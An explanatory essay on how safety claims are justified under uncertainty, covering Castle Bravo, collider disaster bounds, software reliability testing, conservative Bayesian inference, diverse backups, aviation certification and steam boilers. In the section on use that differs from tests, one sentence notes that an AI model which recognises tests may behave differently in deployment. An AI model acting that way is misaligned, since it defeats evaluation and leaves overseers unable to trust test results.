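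The designers of Castle Bravo, a hydrogen bomb that the United States tested in the Marshall Islands on 1 March 1954, treated an unmeasured reaction less carefully. According to Ord and colleagues, they predicted a yield of 4 to 8 megatons and got 15. Fallout reached inhabited islands and a Japanese fishing boat, and one of the crew died. The bomb's fuel contained two forms of lithium. The designers expected neutrons to turn lithium-6 into tritium, which fuses easily, and they treated lithium-7 as nearly inert. But a fast enough neutron breaks lithium-7 into helium and tritium and leaves a neutron free. The extra tritium meant more fusion, and the neutrons from that fusion split more of the uranium around the fuel. (Ord and colleagues describe the overlooked process as the decay of lithium-7, but lithium-7 is stable and breaks up only when something hits it.)

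When a reaction rate had not been measured, LA-602 used the largest value physicists thought possible, whereas the Bravo calculation used roughly zero. The LA-602 approach is much safer, although it does not protect against a reaction nobody has thought of.

### Cosmic rays and strangelets

Later worries were about particle colliders, especially the Relativistic Heavy Ion Collider (RHIC) at Brookhaven in New York, which collides gold nuclei, and the Large Hadron Collider (LHC) at CERN near Geneva, which collides protons and lead nuclei. Critics raised three possibilities. A collision might create a strangelet, a hypothetical lump of matter that contains "strange" quarks as well as the two kinds found in ordinary nuclei, and the strangelet might convert all the matter it touched into strange matter. A collision might also create a tiny black hole that swallowed the planet, or it might trigger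 vacuum decay. If empty space is not in its lowest energy state, a bubble of the lower state could form and expand at the speed of light, destroying everything it reached.

Before RHIC started, Brookhaven commissioned *Review of Speculative "Disaster Scenarios" at RHIC*, in which Jaffe, Busza and colleagues (2000) concluded that well-established physical laws "firmly excluded" all of the proposed disaster mechanisms.

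Physicists also argued from observation that such collisions already happen in nature. Cosmic rays, fast particles from space, constantly hit the Earth and other bodies. *Review of the Safety of LHC Collisions* (Ellis, Giudice and colleagues, 2008), which became CERN's official safety report, compared these impacts with the LHC's collisions. A cosmic-ray proton striking the atmosphere needs an energy of 10^17 electronvolts to match an LHC collision. About 5 × 10^-14 cosmic rays with at least that energy hit each square centimetre of the Earth every second, so more than 3 × 10^22 have hit the planet over 4.5 billion years. The LHC's two largest detectors each expected about 10^17 collisions in their lifetimes. Cosmic rays have therefore produced the equivalent of the LHC's programme about 100,000 times on Earth, and about a billion times on the Sun, without destroying either.

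The comparison has a gap because the products of cosmic-ray and collider collisions can move at very different speeds. When a cosmic ray hits a nucleus at rest, the products keep moving at almost the speed of light. In a collider, two beams meet head-on, and the products can be nearly at rest. A fast strangelet would probably break up on hitting a nucleus, while a slow one might survive and begin to absorb matter. The Moon's survival could therefore mean only that fast strangelets are harmless.

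Dar, De Rújula and Heinz (1999), in *Will relativistic heavy-ion colliders destroy our planet?*, closed this gap by considering cosmic rays that occasionally collide head-on in space with nearly equal and opposite momentum. Any strangelets from those collisions would be slow. The strangelets would drift in interstellar gas until some of it formed new stars, then destroy those stars in explosions resembling supernovae.

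Let p be the probability that one collision at RHIC makes a slow strangelet. Dar and colleagues calculated that an average star like the Sun would contain about 10^16 × p strangelets. A galaxy of 25 billion stars would lose about 2.5 × 10^16 × p stars a year, if the losses are spread over 10 billion years. Astronomers see fewer than five supernovae per thousand years in a typical galaxy, and Dar and colleagues allowed strangelets to cause at most half of that limit, or 0.0025 a year. So p is below 10^-19. RHIC was to make 20 billion collisions a year, which puts the risk below 2 × 10^-9 per year, or 2 × 10^-8 over its planned ten years.

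Dar and colleagues concluded that RHIC could run safely for 500 million years, but Kent pointed out that this does not follow from their limit. If the risk were as high as the limit allows, RHIC would be expected to produce one dangerous strangelet in 500 million years, and the chance of at least one in that time would be 63%. The limit also depends heavily on energy. For lead collisions at the LHC, Dar and colleagues found a safety margin about 53,000 times smaller, which implies a limit of roughly one in 10,000 a year, and they advised finding better arguments before running that experiment.

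Kent mainly argued that even the RHIC limit was not low enough to reassure anyone by itself. With a world population of six billion, a risk of 2 × 10^-8 means 120 expected deaths. The weakest of the limits that Jaffe and colleagues drew from the survival of the Moon, one in 100,000 over ten years, corresponds to 60,000 expected deaths. In the first version of their review, they had described a limit of about one in 10,000 as leaving a comfortable margin of error. They withdrew such remarks after Kent objected, and said they regarded the theoretical arguments as sufficient.

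Kent says that these figures are limits, not estimates. The same observations fit a true risk of zero, which current theory predicts. Dar and colleagues had claimed that observation alone could establish that RHIC was safe enough. Kent's criticism shows that it could not, but does not show that RHIC was dangerous.

The limits also rest on assumptions. Kent (2000), in *Problems with empirical bounds for strangelet production at RHIC*, listed several ways strangelets might escape them, some of them new. Ellis and colleagues name one, which is that strangelets might decay long before they can enter a star. The supernova argument would then fail, although it needs no assumption about how fast strangelets move when they form. The argument from the Moon requires a strangelet created there to survive only long enough to meet lunar rock, but it fails if the strangelet is moving too fast.

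CERN's report adds a theoretical argument. A strangelet would be held together about as weakly as an ordinary nucleus, while collisions at RHIC produce temperatures above a trillion degrees. Ellis and colleagues compare making a strangelet there to making an ice cube in a furnace. They expected collisions at the LHC to be at least as hot and to have a lower density of the protons and neutrons needed to form a strangelet. Measurements at RHIC fitted the theory, and about 1,000 collisions of lead nuclei would be enough for a first check at the LHC. Such early checks are valuable because they test the theory in the conditions where the argument relies on it.

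### Evidence from our own survival

In *How Unlikely is a Doomsday Catastrophe?*, Tegmark and Bostrom (2005) found a different problem with arguments from survival, which is that observers can exist only in places that have escaped destruction. Even if vacuum decay destroyed the average region of space every 10,000 years, any observer would be living in a region that had not yet been destroyed. The Earth's long history is therefore much weaker evidence of safety than it seems.

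To avoid this bias, they looked for evidence that does not depend on our own survival. For strangelets and black holes, other planets and very old stars mostly provide it, because they could have been destroyed without destroying us. The supernova argument of Dar and colleagues has the same advantage, since we would have lived to see distant stars explode. Such evidence is harder to find for vacuum decay, because a bubble that expands at the speed of light gives no warning.

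Tegmark and Bostrom used the date of the Earth's formation, about 9.1 billion years after the Big Bang. If vacuum decay were frequent, few regions would last long enough to form a planet so late, and most observers would live on planets that had formed earlier. The Earth's late formation implies, with 99.9% confidence, that such catastrophes happen no more than about once per billion years. The Brookhaven review had claimed that natural collisions would cause these disasters at least 1,000 times as often as accelerators would. Tegmark and Bostrom therefore divided their limit by 1,000 to get 10^-12 a year for accelerators, or 0.006 expected deaths a year.

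Ord and colleagues present this as repairing a serious flaw that had gone unnoticed while RHIC ran for five years. But Kent replied in *Comments on an argument of Tegmark and Bostrom* that the repair was also flawed. A black hole or an asteroid can destroy a planet only after the planet has formed. If such disasters strike at a constant rate, a planet that forms late is as likely to survive until life evolves as one that forms early, so we cannot infer the rate from the date of the Earth's formation.

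This objection shows that the date cannot be used for every kind of catastrophe. It is weaker for vacuum decay, which destroys the space where planets would later have formed. In the longer version of their paper, Tegmark and Bostrom need the date only for vacuum decay.

Kent also objects to the factor of 1,000. Jaffe and colleagues had acknowledged that, under sufficiently cautious assumptions, the accelerator risk might be as much as a tenth of the natural risk. That ratio raises the limit to 10^-10 a year, or 0.6 expected deaths. Tegmark and Bostrom had corrected one argument, but their result still depended on the assumptions behind the ratio.

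### Black holes at the LHC

*Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (2017) describes how physicists' arguments that colliders would not create dangerous black holes changed as theory developed. In 1999 they argued that gravity between particles was far too weak for a collider to make a black hole. That argument became unreliable when theorists proposed that space may have extra dimensions, which would make gravity much stronger at very short distances. In 2003 a CERN group relied instead on Hawking radiation, the process by which black holes are expected to evaporate. Some theorists then questioned whether evaporation was certain.

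In *Astrophysical implications of hypothetical stable TeV-scale black holes*, Giddings and Mangano (2008) made three safety arguments, each meant to work if the preceding ones failed. This is better than replacing an argument that no longer holds, because replacement still leaves only one argument.

The first argument was that a black hole made from ordinary particles would decay. In quantum mechanics, an object decays unless a conservation law prevents it, and no such law would protect this kind of black hole, which should last only about 10^-27 seconds. Physicists have derived Hawking radiation, the expected decay process, in several ways that avoid the doubtful steps of the original derivation, but nobody has observed it directly.

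Even if these black holes were stable, most would carry an electric charge because they would form from charged quarks. The Earth would stop charged black holes with masses of up to about 7 trillion electronvolts, half the maximum the LHC could produce, and the Sun would stop much heavier ones. Cosmic rays would already have left many of them in both bodies. Since the Earth and the Sun still exist, charged black holes must be harmless.

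This second argument would not apply to a black hole that lost its charge. A black hole could lose charge by creating pairs of particles in the electric field around it, but this process depends on much the same quantum principles as Hawking radiation. This strengthens the combined case, because if physicists are wrong about those principles, black holes may not evaporate, but they probably will not lose their charge either, and the argument from charge then holds. Both arguments fail only if black holes can lose charge but cannot evaporate. Giddings and Mangano knew of no consistent theory in which this happens, but they could not strictly rule it out, because evaporation involves the black hole's horizon while the loss of charge happens outside it.

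"Astrophysical implications of hypothetical stable TeV-scale black holes" (Giddings and Mangano, 2008) assumes that the black holes are both stable and neutral. A neutral black hole made by a cosmic ray would pass through the Earth and even the Sun, so their survival doesn't show that such black holes are harmless. White dwarfs and neutron stars, however, are dense enough to stop one. How fast a trapped black hole grows depends on the distance below which extra dimensions make gravity stronger than usual. If that distance is less than about 20 nanometres, a black hole inside the Earth would grow too slowly to matter within the lifetime of the solar system. If it is more than about 1.5 nanometres, black holes made by cosmic rays would have destroyed dense stars that astronomers can still see. The two ranges overlap, so together they cover every case.

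Giddings and Mangano chose unfavourable assumptions for both cases, with black holes growing as fast as possible in the Earth and as slowly as possible in dense stars. Their argument also avoids the uncertain physics of the horizon, because a black hole can only grow to a dangerous size by pulling in matter from distances far larger than itself, where physicists have tested the relevant laws well. The argument relies instead on claims about cosmic rays and stars, which could be wrong for other reasons.

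A safety argument about one collider does not automatically extend to a more powerful one. In *Possibility of hypothetical stable micro black hole production at future 100 TeV collider*, Sokolov and Pshirkov (2016) repeated this kind of analysis for a proposed machine with about seven times the LHC's collision energy, and added astrophysical sources of black holes that nobody had considered before.

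### From "no significant risk" to "no danger"

Giddings and Mangano concluded that there was "no risk of any significance whatsoever" from such black holes. Ellis and colleagues went further and found "no basis for any conceivable threat" from the LHC. *The Black Hole Case* (2009), a legal analysis, reports that CERN's Scientific Policy Committee then called their work "proof" and declared that it excluded any possibility of danger. It also notes that the dense-star argument relied on eight particular white dwarfs, a detail that the official report omitted.

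No new evidence supported the added certainty. The official report relied mainly on Giddings and Mangano's paper for its case against stable black holes, and Mangano was one of the report's five authors. He and Giddings had given the safety group their paper before making it public. None of this suggests that the physics was wrong, but the report was not an independent check of the paper, and a mistake that Mangano missed in one could easily remain in the other.

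Ord and colleagues asked how reliable the LHC safety arguments would have to be. They assumed, for illustration, that society would accept 1,000 expected deaths from the experiment. With 6.5 billion people alive, the probability of disaster must then be below about 1.5 × 10^-7. If the safety case has a one in 10,000 chance of failing, the chance of disaster given failure has to be below 0.15%. If the chance of failing is one in 1,000, the limit is 0.015%. Ord and colleagues thought that showing the risk was below either limit would require a substantial argument that nobody had made, and said that the safety assessment should not end with the existing report.

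Some physicists had already rejected this kind of reasoning in reply to Kent. Alvaro De Rújula, who led the CERN panel on strangelets and helped derive the supernova limit, told *New Scientist* in 2000 that it was "absurd" to multiply the limit by the world's population. The multiplication is ordinary risk analysis when used to test whether a limit is reassuring by itself, although he would be right if anyone had presented the product as a forecast. A limit that allows 120 expected deaths is not enough for anyone who would refuse an experiment that was certain to kill 120 people.

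A better reply, which Jaffe and colleagues made for RHIC, is that theory already excludes the danger. The strength of this reply depends on how much confidence the theory deserves. For the LHC, a physicist could also use theory to argue that disaster is unlikely even if the safety case fails. Disaster would require extra dimensions of the right kind, and the LHC would have to make black holes. At least one would have to stay in the Earth, although Giddings and Mangano expected most to escape its gravity. These conditions make a low probability plausible, but they are not independent of each other or of the safety case, so multiplying small guessed probabilities for each could greatly understate the risk.

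RHIC and the LHC have since run for many years without disaster. This is weaker evidence of safety than it appears, because nobody would have survived a fast catastrophe to report it, and a slow one might not yet be visible.

### What a second argument adds

If two safety arguments each have a 1% chance of failing and their failures are independent, the chance that both fail is 0.01 × 0.01, or one in 10,000.

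Now suppose that half of each argument's 1% comes from a single shared flaw, such as a wrong theory that both rely on. The shared flaw has a probability of 0.5% and defeats both arguments at once. If it is absent, each still has about a 0.5% chance of failing by itself. The chance that both fail is then

0.005 + 0.995 × 0.005025² ≈ 0.005025,

or about one in 200. The second argument has halved the doubt, where complete independence would have reduced it a hundredfold. As with layered safeguards that share a cause of failure, adding a third of the same kind would achieve almost nothing.

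It is useful for a reviewer to ask how likely the second argument is to hold if the first has failed. In this example, that probability is 99% if the arguments are independent and about 50% if they share the flaw. The argument from charge may be more likely to hold if black holes do not evaporate, so the two arguments together may give more assurance than independent ones would.

Kent warns that the limits from cosmic rays and the theoretical case against strangelets are not independent, because turning a count of supernovae into a limit on risk requires assumptions about how strangelets form, move and decay. If strangelets unexpectedly turned out to exist, those assumptions would also be in doubt. The two kinds of argument still support each other, but multiplying their chances of failure together would wrongly treat them as independent.

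Safety engineers call this kind of case a multi-legged argument. In 2007 Bev Littlewood and David Wright published a mathematical study of one for software, with one leg based on testing and the other on verification, a formal check that the program meets its specification. In a plausible example, adding the second leg cut the doubt about the safety claim to a third of its previous level. They also found cases in which an entirely favourable second leg lowered confidence in the claim. They took no position on how often this happens when experts judge real systems.

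An invented example shows how a second clean test result can reduce confidence in safety. An engineer thinks a machine is as likely to be safe as unsafe. With a working detector, the machine's weekly alarm log is clean 30% of the time if the machine is safe and 2% of the time if it is unsafe. Even the safe figure is low because harmless faults usually set off an alarm or two. The detector also has a 10% chance of being broken, in which case it always produces a clean log. After one clean week, the probability that the machine is safe rises from 50% to 76%. After a second, it falls to 64%, because a working detector so rarely produces two clean logs in a row that this one is probably broken. If the second log had come from a separate detector with the same chance of being broken, the probability would have risen to 91%.

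## Reliability shown by testing, and the probability that a system has no faults

Developers can run a system and count its failures even when theory gives little guidance about how it will behave. A long record without failures is evidence of reliability, even if nobody understands why the system works, but it supports a much weaker claim than people tend to expect.

Suppose a system fails at a constant but unknown rate of λ failures an hour. The chance that it runs for T hours without failing is e^(−λT). The usual 95% upper bound on λ is the rate at which a clean run of that length would happen only 5% of the time:

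e^(−λT) = 0.05, so λ = −ln(0.05)/T ≈ 3/T.

Statisticians call this the rule of three. After 3,000 hours without a failure, the upper bound on the failure rate is one per 1,000 hours. For a system that acts only on demand, such as an emergency shutdown, 3,000 demands without a failure support a claim that the probability of failure per demand is below 1 in 1,000.

Supporting a claim of one failure per billion hours takes three billion hours of testing without a failure, which is about 340,000 years. Testing ten thousand copies in parallel would still take 34 years, and if a single failure occurred in that time, the test would no longer support the claim.

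Aviation regulators set a target of at most about one occurrence per billion flight hours for each kind of failure that could bring down an airliner. Littlewood and Rushby (2012), in *Reasoning About The Reliability Of Diverse Two-Channel Systems*, explain where this target comes from. A fleet of 100 aircraft, each flying 3,000 hours a year for 33 years, flies about ten million hours in total. If each aircraft has 100 kinds of potentially catastrophic failure, and none of them should happen in the life of the fleet, each kind can happen at most about once per billion hours.

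### Attempts to shorten the testing

In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, Butler and Finelli (1993) considered whether the long testing time could be avoided with methods such as reliability growth models, in which testers fix each bug as it appears and extrapolate the falling failure rate. In a program from an earlier experiment, the chance of failure per input fell from 98% after the first fix to 0.08% after the sixth. If that trend continued, testers would have to remove 23 bugs to reach a one in a billion chance of failure on a ten-hour flight. Finding the 23rd alone would take about 340,000 years. Across the six programs in the experiment, finding the last bug needed to reach that target would take between 45,000 and 680,000 years.

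Testing has diminishing returns because the faults that cause the most failures tend to show up first. *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems* (Littlewood and Strigini, 1993) gives figures for a command and control system in which increasing testing nearly twelvefold increased the average time to failure less than fourfold. In some large systems, about a third of the faults each caused an error only about once in 5,000 years of running. A fix can also introduce a new fault, and only another long run without failures would give much confidence that it hasn't.

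Another idea is to have separate teams write three versions of a program and use the majority output. If each version fails once in a million runs, and the failures are independent, two or more fail together about three times in a trillion. But when John Knight and Nancy Leveson tested 27 versions of a program on a million inputs, the versions failed together far more often than independence would predict. Some inputs are harder to handle correctly, so programmers working separately can make mistakes on the same ones.

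Butler and Finelli mainly argue, about multiple versions, that testers can't measure how often versions fail together when such failures are rare. Suppose each version fails once in 100,000 hours. If the versions failed independently, we would expect about three joint failures per ten billion hours, but the true rate might be one per ten million. A hundred years of testing would probably show no joint failures at either rate, so the developers could believe the system to be hundreds of times safer than it is.

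Littlewood and Strigini reach a similar limit through Bayes' theorem. A person who starts with no opinion about a program, and then sees it run for 1,000 hours without failing, should give even odds that it will run for another 1,000 without failing. To give even odds for a billion hours, they would need to see a billion hours of testing without a failure. If they start with a more favourable opinion, most of their final confidence comes from that opinion. A developer's good record doesn't add much confidence. If a method has produced a good enough system n times out of n, the chance that it succeeds next time is (n + 1)/(n + 2), so after ten successes in a row there is still a one in twelve chance that the next system won't be good enough.

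These results don't rule out measuring software reliability in general. Butler and Finelli calculate that a system handling ten inputs a second needs over a million years of testing to meet their target, but one handling a single input a day needs only 1.3 years if testers can run ten inputs a second. In *The Utility and Practicality of Quantifying Software Reliability*, Ashmore (2014) argues that developers can measure reliability in at least one meaningful case, though probably not in all. He thinks they should do so where they can, because British law expects them to reduce risk to as low as reasonably practicable. He adds that a developer who only follows a standard may miss a chance to reduce it further.

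In a later article, *Validation of ultra-high dependability…* (2011), Littlewood and Strigini complained that readers had credited them with a universal limit of 1 in 10,000 or 1 in 100,000. They had never given one, because the limit depends on the system and on the evidence people can collect about it. Cheap computers can now simulate far more tests than in 1993, so the main doubt moves from the number of tests to whether the simulation is realistic and whether the checking program recognises every failure.

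### How doubt limits a claim

The main protection system of Sizewell B, a British nuclear reactor, ran on software and was meant to fail on no more than 1 in 10,000 demands. In the early 1990s, the regulators only partly believed that it would meet this target, and experts could not agree that the evidence was strong enough. A review of the whole plant found that 1 in 1,000 would be enough, partly because a simpler hardware system backed up the software. The regulators accepted that figure, and tests after licensing supported it.

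Bishop, Bloomfield and colleagues (2011), in *Towards a Formalism for Conservative Claims about the Dependability of Software-based Systems*, recall that people at one stage seemed to reason as follows: we are fairly confident of 1 in 10,000, so we can safely treat 1 in 1,000 as true. They worked out when this is justified. Let y be the claimed probability of failure, and let x be the doubt, meaning the probability that the true figure is worse than y. In the worst case, the system fails with probability y if the claim is true and fails every time if it is false. The overall probability of failure is then

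(1 − x)y + x = x + y − xy.

The general formula for unsound arguments applies here, with harm certain whenever the argument fails. With 1% doubt about a claim of 0.01%, the total probability of harm is 0.01 + 0.0001 − 0.000001, or about 1.01%. This is roughly 100 times the claimed figure, and nearly all of it comes from the doubt. Making the claim ten times stronger would lower the total only to 1.001%, whereas halving the doubt would lower it to 0.51%. To treat 1 in 1,000 as a safe figure, an expert would need 99.91% confidence in the claim of 1 in 10,000.

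Such confidence is hard to justify for a long argument. *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* examines a fragment, with only seven parts, of a case about cyber misuse. To have 95% confidence in the whole fragment, an assessor needs 99.3% confidence in each part. The remaining 5% doubt would make the worst-case probability of failure at least 5%, however strong the claim.

A few successes rule out the original worst case, a system that always fails, because it would have failed already. The worst case is then a system that fails often enough to matter but rarely enough that it could plausibly have passed the tests so far. Bishop and colleagues give the example of an expert who is 99% sure that a system fails on no more than 0.05% of demands. The table shows the highest probability of failure consistent with that belief as the number of demands handled without failure grows.

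| Clean demands | Expert gives no chance that the system is fault-free | Expert gives a 50% chance | Expert gives a 90% chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.05% | 1.02% | 1.00% |
| 50 | 0.057% | 0.032% | 0.012% |
| 1,000 | 0.050% | 0.019% | 0.003% |

Fifty demands without a failure remove most of the penalty for doubt. But if an expert gives no chance that the system is fault-free, the expert's figure can never fall below 0.05%, however long testing continues, because the original belief included nothing about how far below 0.05% the true figure might be. The figures in the other two columns keep falling as testing continues.

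### Possible perfection

The last two columns depend on an idea that Littlewood and Rushby call possible perfection. Software doesn't wear out, so either it contains a fault that could cause a critical failure, or it will never fail in that way. People usually can't know which, but they can estimate the probability that the software is fault-free. The claim "it cannot fail" can then be restated as, for example, "there is a 99% chance that it cannot fail", and evidence can raise or lower that probability.

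Estimating the probability that a system has no faults is most useful when the system will be used many times. A small risk on each demand adds up, but a system with a 99% chance of being fault-free has at most a 1% chance of ever failing, however many demands it faces. This approach also suits the way engineers work. Code reviews and simple designs are meant to leave no faults, so they are better evidence that a program is fault-free than that it fails at a particular tiny rate. Littlewood and Strigini made this point in 2011 and criticised standards that turn good practice directly into a failure rate.

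Allowing for the possibility that a program has no faults helps much less when the program is too complex for anyone to believe it is fault-free. An expert who sees only a 0.1% chance that it has no faults gains almost nothing by including that chance in the assessment.

Testing can raise the probability that a system is fault-free, but it does so more slowly when the possible faults rarely cause failures. Suppose an engineer gives a program a 50% chance of being fault-free and a 50% chance of having a fault that causes one failure per 1,000 demands on average. After 5,000 demands without a failure, the probability that the program is fault-free is 99.3%. If the possible fault would instead cause one failure per million demands, the same tests raise the probability only to 50.1%. Bishop and colleagues show that enough demands without a failure can bring confidence in fault-freeness arbitrarily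 close to certainty, but the number required depends on how rare the remaining failures could be, which nobody knows in advance.

In *Modeling the probability of failure on demand (pfd) of a 1-out-of-2 system*, Zhao, Littlewood and colleagues avoid some of this difficulty by requiring only "quasi-perfection". A quasi-perfect system may have faults, but they are so unlikely to cause a failure that a whole fleet would probably never have one. For most decisions, this is as good as having no faults.

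### Conservative Bayesian inference and self-driving cars

The method behind these calculations is now called conservative Bayesian inference. Experts rarely have a complete set of beliefs about a failure rate, so the analyst asks for only one or two beliefs that they can defend. The analyst then considers every complete set consistent with those beliefs and chooses the one that gives the least favourable answer after the test results. This avoids inventing convenient details, but it can't correct an expert's belief that is wrong.

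Human drivers in the United States have roughly one fatal accident per 100 million miles, so by the rule of three a self-driving car would have to drive 300 million miles without one to show that it is no worse. In 2016, Nidhi Kalra and Susan Paddock of the RAND Corporation used a slightly higher death rate and got 275 million miles. In 2019, Xingyu Zhao and another group of colleagues applied conservative Bayesian inference to the problem, to see how much less driving could be needed given knowledge of the car's design.

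A simple version shows the effect. Suppose engineers are 90% sure, before any road tests, that their car is at least ten times safer than a human driver. In the least favourable case, there is a 90% chance that the car is exactly ten times safer and a 10% chance that it is very slightly worse than a human. After M hundred million miles without a fatal accident, the odds that the car is at least as safe as a human are

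(0.9/0.1) × e^(−0.1M)/e^(−M) = 9 × e^(0.9M).

95% confidence requires odds of 19 to 1, and reaching them takes about 83 million miles. If the engineers are only 50% sure at the start, they need about 327 million miles, which is more than the rule of three requires. The prior belief can therefore replace more than 200 million miles of driving, so a regulator should ask for correspondingly good evidence for it.

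Companies also update a car's software while they test it. Strictly speaking, the miles driven before an update are evidence about a different system. If the update was small, they are still some evidence about the new one, but there is no accepted way to calculate how much.

### A simple backup for a complex system

At Sizewell B, the main protection system had about 100,000 lines of code, so nobody could plausibly claim that it was fault-free. The hardware backup was much simpler, so that claim was at least conceivable for it. Littlewood and Rushby show that a pair like this is easier to assess than two complex systems.

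Call the complex system A and the simple one B, and suppose that either can shut down the reactor alone. Let pA be the probability that A fails on a demand, and pB the probability that B has a fault. The pair can fail only if A fails and B has a fault. Littlewood and Rushby assume the worst about B, which is that if it has any fault, it fails whenever A does. The probability that both fail is then at most

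pA × pB.

We can't simply multiply the failure rates of two complex systems, A and B, to find how often both fail, because a demand that defeats one is more likely to be a hard one, and so more likely to defeat the other. But we can multiply A's failure rate by the chance that B has a fault, because whether B has a fault doesn't change from one demand to the next. Once we know how often A fails, learning that B has a fault gives us no reason to think that A is more likely to fail this time. If A fails on 1 in 1,000 demands and B has a 1% chance of containing a fault, the chance that both fail on a given demand is at most 1 in 100,000.

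The result has conditions. B has to be free of every fault that could cause a critical failure, including faults in its specification, so a proof that B meets a mistaken specification isn't enough. The assessors also need to know pA and pB, and their estimates may be linked. If A fails a test, they may suspect that the designers misunderstood what the reactor needs, and then they should trust B less as well. Littlewood and Rushby deal with this by adding a probability C of common-cause failure:

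C + (1 − C) × pA × pB.

They suggest 1 in 100,000 for C, which is also the limit that British nuclear guidance recommends for such failures. The total in the example is then about 2 in 100,000. If engineers improved both pA and pB to 1 in 10,000, their product would fall to 1 in 100 million, but C would keep the total at about 1 in 100,000. According to Littlewood and Strigini's 2011 article, the protection system of a reactor then proposed for Britain was required to fail on no more than one in a billion demands, a claim that no backup could support with this value of C.

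An Airbus A340 had a failure of this kind in February 2005 on a flight from Hong Kong to London. Two engines stopped because their tanks were empty, although other tanks held plenty of fuel. The crew landed safely in Amsterdam. Two computers managed the fuel, and the aircraft used whichever was rated healthier. The computer in use was working out the right commands but couldn't send them. A separate device could detect low fuel, but the warning system used its signal only if both computers had failed. The designers' mistake about what counts as a healthy computer disabled both the fuel system and the alarm that should have caught the problem.

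### When use differs from the tests

All these methods assume that the system will face the same kinds of demand in use as in the tests, at the same frequencies, that someone notices every failure, and that the system does not change. The formulas' results do not show whether any of these assumptions is false.

The European rocket Ariane 5 failed on its first flight, in 1996, because of guidance software that had worked well on Ariane 4. Ariane 5 picked up horizontal speed faster, and one number became too large for the space the program had set aside for it. The backup unit ran the same software and failed in the same way, and the rocket broke up about 40 seconds into the flight. Ariane 4's record was good evidence about Ariane 4 flights, but more of those flights would not have revealed the problem.

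Mechanical engineers can partly protect themselves by testing beyond the expected load. A beam that holds ten tonnes will normally hold five. Littlewood and Strigini explain that software usually has no equivalent, because it fails on particular combinations of inputs rather than when some stress gets too high. They knew of no way to test a program in one environment and calculate its reliability in another. An AI model that recognises tests is even harder to assess, because it may behave differently in use even when the inputs are the same.

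An assessor can at least count the chance that the tests were unrepresentative as part of the doubt about the claim. Assuming that the system would always fail in that case is very pessimistic, but to justify a lower probability of failure, the assessor needs a reason, from theory or from experience of the new conditions, to think that the system would usually work under them.

### How aviation gets low accident rates

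People who find this argument too pessimistic often point to aviation. Airlines have fewer than one fatal accident per million flights. Computers have controlled many of their aircraft for decades, although nobody tested the software for 340,000 years.

Regulators never required such a test. According to the certification guidance quoted in Littlewood and Strigini's 1993 paper, no available method could estimate the probability of software errors with enough confidence, so the guidance sets no numerical requirement for them and describes good development practice instead. *Design for validation* reports that when Britain certified the Airbus A320, the head of avionics at its Civil Aviation Authority admitted that the authority could not fully verify the software.

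Aviation relies on more than careful programming. The rules require that no single failure cause a catastrophe, so aircraft have several engines and sources of air data. Airbus uses software of more than one design in its flight controls, and Littlewood and Rushby report that this software has flown for an enormous number of hours with apparently no critical failure. A software fault did cause an A330 accident near Learmonth, Australia, in 2008, but the fault was in a part that had no backup of a different design. Manufacturers can also change a trusted design in small steps, and investigators look for lessons when something goes wrong. After the A340 ran short of fuel, they recommended that the separate alarm always be able to warn the crew.

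Littlewood and Rushby think that the development rules work mainly by making software likely to be fault-free, and that aviation's record supports this. Their explanation is reasonable, because careful work would more easily produce a program with no critical faults than one with a failure rate of exactly one in a billion. But the record is weaker evidence for the official target than it looks. A fleet of 1,000 aircraft flying 3,000 hours a year each would accumulate 30 million hours in ten years. If none had a catastrophic software failure, the rule of three would give an upper bound of one failure per ten million hours, which is a hundred times the target rate of one per billion hours.

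Small changes to an established design can also cause accidents. The Boeing 737 had been flying for half a century when Boeing added a function to the 737 MAX that could push the nose down automatically. The function relied on a single sensor, and when that sensor gave false readings, the function contributed to two crashes, in 2018 and 2019, that killed 346 people. The software did what its designers had specified. Most of the 737's flying history came from versions without the function.

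So aviation gives good reason to think that engineers can build very reliable systems, but not that they can prove this reliability before the systems enter service. Littlewood and Strigini suggested in 2011 that a system could enter service under a less demanding requirement, with society deciding openly whether to accept the extra risk. The requirement could become stricter as experience accumulated. This is sensible for systems whose early failures would be limited enough for people to learn from them.

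## Mature and immature theories, and what each can support

Engineers need a theory to predict how a system will behave in conditions unlike those in the tests, and what they can claim depends on how well people have checked that theory.

A theory matures gradually, and always for some purpose. Where the purpose is safety, these signs matter most:

- People have tested its predictions at the precision that the decision needs.
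- They know the conditions in which it stops working.
- Accidents rarely reveal a kind of failure that engineers had not already listed.
- Specialists working separately use the same methods and get similar answers.
- Investigators can explain failures, and their findings change later designs.

None of this requires the theory to be exactly true. *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions* uses the term "felicitous falsehoods" for useful simplifications, and asks developers to show that theirs are "true enough" for the decision. Agreement among specialists is probably the weakest sign of a mature theory. Ord and colleagues mention that biologists thought humans had 48 chromosomes instead of 46 for more than 30 years.

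A theory's maturity does not determine whether it is true. *Learning from Ignorance* (Thomson, 2013), a history of pressure vessels, describes how Alan Griffith worked out in 1921 why brittle materials break, decades before engineers made wide use of his work. Ptolemy's astronomy was mature but wrongly put the Earth at the centre of everything, yet for over a thousand years it predicted the planets' positions well enough for naked-eye observers.

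The maturity of a theory is separate from the complexity of the system it describes. A bottle of gas contains an enormous number of molecules, but simple, well-tested laws predict its pressure. An early steam boiler was little more than a metal shell with water inside, and nobody could say when it would burst.

### Boilers

Nancy Leveson, who had tested the 27 program versions with John Knight, compared steam boilers with software in a 1992 paper, reprinted in IEEE PSES's *Product Safety Engineering Newsletter* (2021). James Watt limited the steam in his engines to 5 to 15 pounds per square inch because he thought higher pressures too likely to cause explosions. After his patent expired in 1800, other engineers soon built high-pressure engines. They quickly learned a great deal about the engine but understood little about the boiler, the part that exploded. The US Commissioner of Patents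 estimated that 233 steamboat explosions killed 2,562 people between 1816 and 1848.

Engineers believed that two devices would stop boilers from exploding: a valve that let out steam at a dangerous pressure, and a lead plug that melted if the boiler got too hot. But the number of explosions kept rising. A valve set for a sound boiler does not protect one weakened by corrosion or a crack, because the weakened boiler can burst at its normal pressure. Leveson adds that the designers expected careful operators, but many had little training and could get more work out of the engine by overriding the valve.

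Rules and inspections helped long before theory did. An American law of 1852 reduced accidents on steamboats, but it did not cover locomotives or factories. In 1905 boiler explosions killed 14 people in Britain, which by then enforced high standards, and 383 in the United States. One of the American explosions destroyed a shoe factory in Brockton, Massachusetts, and killed 58 people. An inspector had examined the boiler three months earlier. The New York Times reported that "there was no knowledge that it was not in good condition", and Thomson points out the double negative.

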